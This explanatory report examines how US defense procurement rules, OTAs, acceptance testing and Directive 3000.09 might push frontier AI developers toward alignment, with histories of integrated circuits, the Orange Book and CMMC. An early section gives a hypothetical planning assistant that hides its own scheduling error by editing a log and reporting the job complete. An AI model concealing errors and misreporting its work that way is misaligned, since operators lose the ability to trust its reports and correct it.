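# Defense procurement and test requirements as levers on frontier AI safety

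## How a military buyer can influence what an AI developer does

Defense procurement is the process by which a country's armed forces buy equipment, software and services. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its suppliers now include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon attaches conditions to what it buys and tests products against them, so a contract is one way for a government to get safety work out of these companies without first passing a law to regulate them. But a contract might instead lead a developer to treat "safe" as meaning only "does its military job". How far either can happen depends heavily on the details of the procurement process.

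### Alignment, reliability and mission assurance

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers, users and the public intend, including when nobody is checking. Reliability, a narrower engineering term, is a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. Mission assurance, the commander's concern, is confidence that a system will be available and do its assigned military task when needed.

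Imagine a planning assistant that schedules supply flights for an air base. Its schedules are accurate and it is never down when the planners need it. One night it books the same aircraft twice. Owning up would mean missing the deadline, so the assistant moves some cargo to a morning flight, edits the log to remove the clash and reports the schedule complete. The cargo arrives in time and the operator never learns of the mistake. By the usual measures of accuracy and uptime the assistant is as reliable as it was the day before, and the base got its supplies, so the mission was never in doubt. The assistant is misaligned all the same. Its operator would have wanted to know, and next time the hidden error may matter. (The properties come apart in the other direction too: an assistant that admits every error but crashes twice a day is candid and unreliable.)

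The boundary between these properties can move, though, because reliability is relative to what someone required. If the buyer had required in writing that the assistant show its operator every correction, the doctored log would be a failure to perform as required, and the buyer could act on it. Whether contracts can influence alignment therefore depends in good part on whether anyone can turn an alignment property into a written requirement that a test can check.

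### The stages of a purchase

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the Pentagon adds its own supplement. The FAR Council, which is responsible for the regulation, has been reissuing it part by part in a shorter form. The Pentagon's first 31 "class deviations", which apply the new structure before formal rule-making, took effect on 1 February 2026 under the Department of War's *DoW Rollout of RFO Class Deviations* (2025).

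A purchase begins with a specification, the written statement of what the buyer needs. Under Part 11 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, agencies state their needs as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics. Some alignment properties can be written this way. For example, "show the operator every change to the schedule" is a function. A buyer would find it harder to require a particular training method, because agencies should not dictate detailed designs prematurely and normally may not require a feature peculiar to one manufacturer. Officials may also label performance levels as targets instead of minimums, and a missed target gives the buyer only weak grounds for refusal. Where commercial products cannot meet a requirement, agencies should in appropriate cases modify the requirement. If every model on the market failed an honesty test, this rule would arguably be a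 reason to ease the test.

The buyer then chooses a vendor. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the criteria for most commercial products can be as general as technical capability, price and past performance. *Subpart 15.3* of the codified regulation requires the buyer to consider quality in every source selection, through factors such as technical excellence or management capability. These headings are broad enough to let an official decide whether to reward a bidder's alignment testing.

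Contract clauses bind the winning developer for the life of the contract. A clause could, for example, require the developer to report incidents or to give notice before it replaces one model version with another. For commercial software, however, Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* favors the seller by default. Agencies accept the license that the seller customarily offers the public, to the extent that the license is lawful and meets the government's needs. A developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, can become part of the contract through that license and then binds the buyer as well.

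When a developer delivers a system, the military tests it before accepting it. The formal process, test and evaluation, consists of developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and operational testing, which checks whether it works in realistic use. Weapons with autonomous functions face further test requirements under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* grades each "nonconformance", or departure from the contract's requirements, as critical, major or minor. A critical nonconformance is likely to create hazardous conditions or prevent a vital mission. A major one is likely to cause failure or materially reduce usefulness, and all others are minor. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, should reject anything that does not conform in all respects. They may still accept an item with a critical nonconformance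 for reasons such as economy or urgency, but only after technical advice that it is safe and will serve its purpose, and they must then obtain a lower price or other compensation.

All of this depends on the contract's wording. If the contract for the planning assistant specified only accuracy and uptime, the doctored log would probably not count as a nonconformance of any grade.

Part 46 contains a category that fits AI models rather well. "Complex items" have qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", so the buyer must establish conformance progressively, through measurements and controls during production as well as on the finished article. Agencies must require higher-level quality standards for these items, such as ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. But when the government buys commercial products, it must rely on the seller's existing quality system before delivery,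 unless inspection during production is customary in that market. For commercial services, it relies on the contractor for all inspection and testing before delivery. The government keeps its right to inspect, but a model sold as a commercial service will tend to arrive with little evidence beyond the developer's own.

An accepted model also needs permission to run on military networks, called an authorization to operate, which the Pentagon grants or denies based on security risk. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) covers some of the security requirements for suppliers: industrial security rules for classified information, a federal standard for protecting sensitive unclassified data on company systems, and the government's ability to exclude restricted suppliers from national security systems. A company that cannot meet these requirements cannot do the work. However,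 they concern who can access the data, so a supplier could meet all of them even if the planning assistant edited its log.

The buyer's last point of influence is renewal or termination. Officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that the government can unilaterally terminate an ordinary contract and the contractor generally cannot (*Other Transaction Agreements*, 2025). A bad record also counts against a company in later competitions, where past performance is a criterion. Developers replace their models often, so a buyer that renews for short periods gets repeated chances to test new models and refuse them.

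### Ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement, or OTA, is exempt from most of this system. NASA first used these agreements after 1958, and Congress authorized the Pentagon to use them for research in 1989 and later for prototypes and production. The FAR, its defense supplement and the Competition in Contracting Act do not apply. The parties start with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate who may change the terms, who may terminate the agreement and what happens after a breach. There is no statutory process for settling disputes.

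For OTAs, "prototype" includes a pilot or novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes, according to *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University. A chatbot already on sale to the public can therefore qualify, and the Pentagon used prototype OTAs for its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. GAO found that the Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through OTAs for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2024, about ten times the $1.8 billion of eight years earlier. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for programs on the Pentagon's software purchasing track. A November 2025 memorandum from Secretary Hegseth signaled a coming mandate to use OTAs and other non-FAR methods whenever feasible, according to JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5*.

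This growth makes it harder to impose safety duties through a standard clause. If the FAR Council adopted a clause requiring AI vendors to report every case in which a model deceives its operator, contracting officers buying under the FAR would have to include it wherever the regulation prescribed it. Officials negotiating an OTA would not have to, and the developer could negotiate to leave it out. Congress can close this gap by putting the duty in a statute that covers OTAs, as it has done for other purposes. Under Department of Defense rules, prototype and production agreements worth more than $5 million must give Congress's auditors access to records. The ban on dealing with companies that use certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment also applies to OTAs. So do ethics and national security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

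New clauses are also hard to add to the FAR. Executive Order 14275 limits the regulation to provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". The Department of War's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12* implements this policy for the Pentagon's commercial purchases. A safety clause not required by statute would have to qualify as essential to sound procurement.

Under an OTA, an official who cares about alignment can include a term that no regulation provides for and work out the wording directly with the developer. But the result depends heavily on that official's judgment, and Pentagon officials told GAO that the department may not have enough experienced people. One component had turned down requests for production OTAs for that reason. Some OTAs also let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent, which ordinary contracts generally do not.

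The strongest incentive in a prototype OTA is the chance of a production award, which a company can receive without competing again if it won the prototype agreement competitively and completes the project successfully. The agreement must state the conditions for success, and an official must determine in writing that the project succeeded. But according to DAU, the official can base that finding on any one of three grounds: the project met its key technical goals, it satisfied the agreed metrics, or it produced a "particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. A model that failed an alignment metric could therefore still qualify on another ground. The Congressional Research Service points out that setting clear success criteria before the Pentagon selects a prototype for production is a best practice, not a requirement.

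Ordinary contract clauses may start to apply to a product only at the production stage. Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly for the added protections. This is less reassuring for AI, because the Pentagon has typically used production OTAs for software, information technology and adapted commercial products, which are closer to a frontier model than a missile is.

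### From a requirement to a developer's research

A procurement requirement matters for alignment only if it changes what the people who train and study the models work on. The most direct way to do that is to require the product to pass a test. If the Pentagon refused to buy any assistant that conceals its errors, the developer would have a reason to find out why its models do this. It would also have a reason to train the models just to pass the test, which may be cheaper, so the test has to measure whether a model conceals errors in general, not just whether it behaves well while being tested.

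The Department of Defense holds up the Global Hawk drone as a model case, and its requirements were easy to measure. In 1994 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ordered the drone with a two-page description of the performance it wanted. The aircraft had to reach 60,000 feet, stay up for 24 hours and cost no more than $10 million, and the companies could design it as they liked. A buyer can check those requirements with an altimeter, a clock and an invoice, but has no comparable instrument for measuring whether an AI system is candid with its operator.

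The Pentagon can also pay for research. Because the developer has agreed to do the work, less depends on the threat of refusal, though the buyer still has to specify a useful result and recognize one. Research OTAs cover basic, applied and advanced research, and by default the government's share should not exceed what the other parties contribute. Prototype OTAs must be directly relevant to making military personnel more effective or to improving military systems. A general study of why models deceive fits a research OTA better, while a prototype OTA would better suit a study tied to a particular military task. Ordinary commercial contracts are poorly suited to open-ended research because Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* prohibits contracts that reimburse a seller's costs.

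Disclosure requirements work less directly. A developer that must report how often its models mislead users has to start counting, and the count may prompt research. For that to happen, the contract must define what is reportable, and someone in government must be able to judge the reports and act on them. The commercial rules again limit what agencies can require. Under Part 12, agencies generally cannot make a software seller provide technical information that it does not customarily give the public, and under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, contracting officers must leave the standard clause on reporting nonconforming items out of commercial purchases. An OTA can include whatever reporting the parties agree on. Even then, the public might learn little, because proposals and technical information that companies submit in seeking an OTA can stay exempt from freedom-of-information requests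 for five years.

A military requirement could have its widest effect if other buyers adopt it as a standard, because a developer that would not change its training for one customer might do so for a whole market. For this to work, the standard has to be precise enough for an outsider to check, and enough other customers have to ask for it. The Pentagon is as likely to adopt an existing standard as to set a new one. Part 11 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards, which the private sector runs, instead of government-unique ones wherever such standards exist, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. Where no consensus standard exists, the Pentagon can develop its own.

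Even a measurable requirement does little if the buyer will accept a product that fails it. A contracting officer can accept a defective product when the need is urgent, which is sensible if the defect is a faulty bracket on a truck that soldiers need tomorrow. But the more a command depends on an AI model, the easier it is to claim urgency, and a developer that expects the claim to succeed has little reason to fix a difficult fault.

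The developer also has to want the sale. Congress and the Pentagon favor OTAs largely because many technology companies did not want to sell to the Pentagon. GAO found earlier that concerns about intellectual property, slow awards and the need for a special government accounting system made it an unattractive customer for some of them. A safety condition adds to the burdens that OTAs are supposed to remove. If meeting it costs more than the contract is worth, including any later sales and reputation the contract may bring, the developer's easiest response is to sell to someone else.

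## Earlier attempts to raise technical standards through defense purchasing

The Pentagon has tried before to change what commercial industries build, with mixed results. In the 1960s, missile and space programs helped turn the integrated circuit into a mass-produced component. In the 1980s, the Pentagon tried to get computer makers to sell highly secure operating systems, but very few did. Its latest attempt is a cybersecurity certificate for contractors, but in July 2026 it suspended the most demanding part before it took effect.

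### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) explains why the armed forces wanted integrated circuits, or chips, which combine many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. By 1960 individual components were quite reliable, but a large system contained so many of them that it still failed too often, and many failures occurred in the connections between components. Chips seemed likely to solve both problems.

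In the 1950s the services funded several miniaturization programs, including an Army program that cost $26 million between 1957 and 1963, but none of them produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working version in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the government was interested, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw how to manufacture it. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make circuits, but the government contributed more by buying chips when hardly anyone else would.

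Early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. IBM, the semiconductor makers' largest private customer, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose chips for the guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. The Apollo computer required 200,000 Fairchild chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that the missile's guidance contractor bought $16 million worth of chips in 1965. That was about a fifth of all shipments that year.

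A table in History of Computer Communications, an online history, puts the federal government's share of chip shipments at 100% in 1962, 85% in 1964 and 37% in 1968. (Electronics World put the military's share of 1964 sales at only about 65%, perhaps partly because NASA is a civilian agency.) The government's purchases kept growing, from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, but other customers' purchases grew from essentially nothing to $197 million.

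Costs were already falling steeply by 1963, which the same history attributes to the government's bulk purchases. According to a passage posted in an online forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, the price of an Apollo chip fell from $1,000 in the first order to $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. The thread is weak evidence for exact prices, but the direction is right, since the trade magazine Electronics (1964) was discussing a price war by May 1964.

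Civilian buyers got much of the same quality. Fairchild said that its cheaper industrial chips matched the military versions in everything except operating temperature. Military temperature requirements had already influenced the industry's choice of materials. The armed services became a major source of demand for silicon because they required devices that worked across a wider temperature range than germanium allowed. Silicon output passed germanium output in 1966.

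The government's influence over chipmakers weakened as other customers arrived. Its share of all semiconductor shipments, a broader category than chips, fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. According to Slomovic, commercial companies became less and less willing to make military chips, partly because the market was small. The military also wanted parts that tolerated extreme temperatures and radiation, had its own strict program for assuring reliability, and expected a supplier to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. In 1979 the Pentagon began paying directly for the development of fast military chips, in a program that started at about $200 million and was approaching $1 billion by 1988.

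These figures are good evidence that government orders sustained the chip industry in its first years. We can only guess how long private buyers would have taken to adopt chips without Apollo and Minuteman.

### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, and the military needed to stop users without clearance from reading secret files on the same machine. Existing systems could not do this. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that official "tiger teams" succeeded whenever they tried to get around a system's security controls. In 1972, an Air Force panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the service $100 million a year.

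The Air Force first tried to pay for a secure system itself, but the funding collapsed in 1976. Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, then proposed that the government publish security criteria, that computer makers build ordinary commercial products to meet them, and that a center inside the National Security Agency evaluate the results (Lipner 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). The center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983.

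The criteria ran from class D, the lowest, to A1. The table below gives the main requirement each class added and the number of evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, totaled from Lipner's yearly figures. Some products were evaluated more than once.

| Class | Main demand | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None listed |
| C1 | Users decide who may see or change their files | 1 |
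| C2 | Tighter access control, with audit records | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, which the system enforces whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly defined, documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Use of an approved verification tool to show that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The center's staff regarded B1 as "training wheels". They expected vendors to get existing products through C2, add labels to reach B1, and then start the real work at B2 and above. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above.

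Early plans included a class above A1 that would have required mathematical proof that the program code itself was correct. On one early project, trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such people. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly seven to twenty years to verify a program of 10,000 lines, about the size of SCOMP's security core. So A1 required proof only about the design. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem-proving software, objected that a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program implements it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended the compromise, arguing that a perfect proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong. He also thought full proofs were unrealistic because a vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time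 an evaluation finished.

Neumann's worry about timing was justified. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defense network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full outside trials only in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slower and more expensive than DEC's newer machines, the system did not support Ethernet, and customers were moving from shared computers to individual workstations. DEC canceled it in 1990.

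Evaluations in the lower classes were also difficult because the people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people applied them. For example, C2 required control over access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators argued over whether this included the channels that programs use to communicate with one another. Evaluators also began demanding extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at those levels. In 1988 one contributor to the center's discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors therefore could not know in advance what they would have to build.

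Vendors gave up on the top classes mainly because they could not sell the products, though. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5% more of the market than B3, so the company dropped the formal proofs. Lipner, the DEC manager responsible for canceling the VAX system, blames insufficient demand. He is explaining his own decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers, but Honeywell's experience is consistent with his account.

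The government's own purchasing was part of the problem. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products took so long to develop and evaluate that they were expensive and outdated, so officials bought cheaper, newer ones, and the small market raised unit costs further. One person they quote recalls requests for proposals that seemed to demand strong security, but officials then waived or weakened the requirements. Export controls also restricted sales to allies.

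Commercial customers did not make up the difference. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to data than about secrecy, and they had no equivalent of military clearances. Some military users struggled too. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure email, a system built on the standard security model was almost unusable.

The center responded with a more modest campaign, "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Sixteen evaluations were completed in the six years to 1989 and 60 in the next nine, including 17 in 1994. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so an agency could hardly avoid buying a C2 product. C2's features are now common, but Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway.

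The ratings were also poor predictors of how well products withstood attack. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than others. By then an international scheme was replacing the Orange Book. In 2014 the scheme's American branch concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

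### The turn to commercial products in 1994

While C2 evaluations were at their peak, the Pentagon changed its general approach to standards. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to state the performance they needed and to prefer commercial standards. They could use a detailed military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver. Previously, officials had needed permission to depart from a military standard.

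The two earlier cases help explain the change. Chipmakers had been turning away from the military's special requirements since at least the 1970s, and secure computers built for defense had been expensive and sold badly. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that the budget cuts brought by the end of the Cold War made expensive special-purpose systems harder to justify.

Buying commercial products gave the military newer technology at lower prices, but it meant accepting roughly the level of assurance that other customers would pay for. MacKenzie and Pottinger expected that level to correspond to the Orange Book's division C. Their example is Microsoft's Windows NT, which the defense sector was increasingly using. As of summer 1996, its C2 rating held only for a computer with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive. It is hard to say whether the 1994 policy itself lowered or raised the quality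 of military equipment, because the budget cuts and the growth of commercial computing were also pushing the military toward commercial products.

### The cybersecurity certificate

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, covers how contractors protect information, regardless of what they sell. A standard contract clause already requires this protection, and NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for sensitive unclassified data, sets out the measures. Checking was weak because contractors largely assessed themselves. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's outside assessors, argues that the defense industry has tried self-attestation before and that it failed.

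The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but contractors have given it some support. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that companies doubted their own self-assessment scores even as those scores reached a record high. The Pentagon had decided to bring in outside assessors years earlier, so this finding cannot have influenced that decision, but it suggests that the problem persists.

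The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in 2019 and finalized the rule in October 2024. Phase I let contractors continue to assess themselves. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required contractors and subcontractors that handle controlled unclassified information to pass an assessment by an approved outside firm (Greenberg Traurig, *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, 2026). In May 2026 the program still had only about 100 assessors, and it needed thousands, according to experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026).

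Cost was the other complaint. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small company up to about $593,800. GovConWire reports that the agency's head said CMMC affected more than 100,000 small businesses. If all of them paid the maximum, the total would be nearly $60 billion. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the cost to small businesses at just over $7 billion, which suggests that most firms would pay far less than the maximum or that far fewer of them would need the certificate.

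On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and began a 60-day review. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed prohibitive costs and bureaucracy and acknowledged the shortage of assessors (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Under a companion memorandum, contracting officers had to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

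The duty to protect information remains. Under the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Pentagon enforces the NIST standard for now through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments, so most contractors are back to self-assessment, which CMMC was supposed to replace. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Davies also criticized the program for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October. Because the Pentagon suspended Phase II before it began, CMMC provides evidence of how hard it is to set up outside assessment, but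 not of whether such assessment would have made contractors more secure.

### Market share, measurement, speed and waivers

The government's share of the market explains much of the difference between chips and secure computers. The government bought almost every chip in the first years, so chipmakers had to satisfy it. Lipner concludes that it was never a large enough customer to fundamentally change how vendors built operating systems. The 2025 AI awards, capped at $200 million per company, put the Pentagon much closer to the position it had with operating systems than the one it had with early chips.

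C2 spread despite the military's small share of the market because it required only moderate changes to products vendors already sold, and because commercial customers could use the features. The higher classes required controls that commercial customers had no use for. The history of chips is also consistent with this pattern, since private buyers wanted smaller and more reliable electronics too once the price came down. These cases support the view that a military buyer can speed up an improvement that other customers will eventually want, but has great difficulty sustaining one that they won't. A Pentagon requirement for candor could therefore spread as C2 did if businesses also want AI models that admit their errors, but that demand is conjectural, and the older cases can't confirm it.

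CMMC complicates the point about market share. The Pentagon is the only customer that requires the certificate, but it doesn't have complete control, because a small manufacturer with mostly civilian orders can stop bidding for defense work. The Pentagon gave this as a main reason for the suspension. The argument is plausible, but its main support comes from a small-business agency and a department that both wanted to cut the requirement. That support is also a projected cost, which is weaker evidence than a count of companies that left.

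How easily a requirement could be tested also mattered. A chip's operating temperature and the Global Hawk's altitude are both easy to check, but no comparable test shows that an operating system has no exploitable flaw. The Orange Book's evaluators therefore relied on design documents, arguments and proofs about specifications. The later finding that evaluated products were no harder to attack is strong evidence that these were poor substitutes. Alignment seems closer to computer security in this respect, because the most important failures may be ones that nobody thought to test for.

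Slow evaluation may not fully explain why the top classes failed. Blacker and the VAX system took so long to build and evaluate that the technology around them moved on, but Honeywell's 5% estimate was of how many customers wanted A1, and faster evaluation would not have changed that. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so even a one-year evaluation would often end after the model had been superseded. A certificate for the company's methods would last longer, but it would have the weakness that Davies saw in CMMC, since a company can change its practices the day after an assessor leaves.

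Waivers are the hardest factor to weigh. MacKenzie and Pottinger have testimony that officials waived security requirements, but no count of how often, and they granted the waivers partly because products were already late and expensive. The waivers may have caused the market for secure systems to collapse, or only hastened its collapse. With CMMC, the Pentagon went further and withdrew the requirement for everyone four months before the deadline. Companies that had already paid for an outside assessment lost the advantage it would have given them over competitors that waited. Developers have reason to consider this when deciding how much to spend on a future military safety requirement.

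## Directive 3000.09 and its test requirements, 2012 to 2024

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has set the Pentagon's rules for designing, testing and approving weapons that can choose their own targets. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026. The 2012 and 2023 versions both aim to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Unlike CMMC, which put duties on suppliers, the directive binds only the Pentagon's own organizations, so it can influence an AI developer only through a program that buys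 from that developer.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is one that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. Operator-supervised systems also count as autonomous, although their design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself to impact.

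None of this depends on AI. In 2022 Gregory Allen used the Israeli Harpy drone as an example in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The decades-old Harpy can circle an area for up to nine hours, compare radio emissions with a stored library of enemy radars and attack the source.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are sometimes hard to tell apart. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm could then hunt down the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous.

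The category also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. An Altius used this way is semi-autonomous. Commanders must get senior approval before they switch a weapon to a use that requires it.

Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A human need not approve each shot, so a commander can assess the surroundings, deploy the weapon and then leave it to operate alone. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies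 with the weapon and the situation.

Even senior people in the military have misread the directive. Allen quotes an Army colonel, then responsible for counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorize each engagement. Policy did not require this, and the directive exempted some of the defenses the colonel was working on from its extra reviews. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but neither version of the directive requires a human in the loop.

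### The test requirements

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, which check that the builders followed the specification and that the specification fits the purpose. It must also go through developmental and operational testing. The directive's 2023 version applies these requirements however the Pentagon buys the weapon, so an OTA does not exempt a program from testing.

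Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". For a drone that recognizes vehicles, this means an enemy who repaints trucks, builds decoys and changes tactics after seeing what works. The 2023 text limits the enemy's countermeasures to those that are realistic and practicable. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator.

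The weapon must also be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The 2023 glossary defines "minimize" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". This is weaker than requiring the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The definition is reasonable for a weapon, but it makes the acceptable level of safety depend partly on the mission. The directive sets no numerical limits. Testers check that AI is robust "according to design requirements", so much depends on what those requirements specify, as with the planning assistant that edited its log.

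Testing must go beyond the written requirements and include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 version covered only behavior that resulted from complex operating environments. The 2023 version drops that limit, so the wording now also fits behavior caused by how a developer trained a model. This is probably the closest the directive comes to a test for misalignment, though it gives no method for the analysis.

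The operator's interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. If the planning assistant were part of a weapon, its doctored log would arguably break this rule.

Testing continues after a weapon passes its initial operational tests. The 2012 version required new tests after any change, including a regression test, which checks that new software has not broken something that worked before. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate" testing of changes as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's head of operational testing. This is less strict as written than the 2012 requirement. The added discretion may be unavoidable when software changes every few weeks, but it also makes it easier to test less. The organization that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for further tests.

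### One drone program and its two reviews

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles a valley for several hours, recognizes mobile missile launchers with a machine-learning vision system and dives on them, even when the enemy is jamming its radio. The operator chooses the valley and the type of target, but not the individual launcher. A type of target is not a specific target group, so this drone is an autonomous weapon, and senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding.

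The team first trains the vision system and flies prototypes over a test range. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the 2023 revision, said the directive does not cover this science and technology stage. The team needs approval before "formal development", which starts after the preliminary design review for all but the largest programs. If the team is unsure whether its drone qualifies, the Army can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members include lawyers, testers and representatives of the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office.

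The development review needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who look mostly at designs and plans. The design must allow appropriate human judgment and keep the drone within its commander's limits. If the drone's radio were jammed and it couldn't finish within those limits, it would have to break off, because it couldn't get more input from its operator. The officials also check how the design handles risks to non-targets, such as a fuel truck that looks like a launcher from above, and guards against failure, tampering and hacking. The program must show them a preliminary legal review, plans for following the Pentagon's AI principles, and a test plan whose rigor matches the harm that an unintended attack could do.

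Once the drone is ready for use, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman review it again, joined by the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. By then, tests must have assessed the drone's performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators need adequate training, written tactics and an interface they can readily understand. The program must also have a monitoring system and a completed legal review. "Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the Army could not avoid the review by calling the drone an experiment and sending it into combat.

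If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt radar trucks in a desert, the new targets and surroundings would probably differ "substantially" from those the officials approved, and the drone would need both reviews again. It is less clear whether retraining the vision system on winter images would require new reviews. Allen warned in 2022 that repeating the senior review after every retraining could make the review an insurmountable barrier. He proposed that the officials instead approve the procedure for producing and testing updates, and list the new features that would trigger another review. The 2023 version of the directive leaves more to judgment, requiring review of a new algorithm if it differs enough to fall outside the earlier approval.

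Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous use.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
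- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

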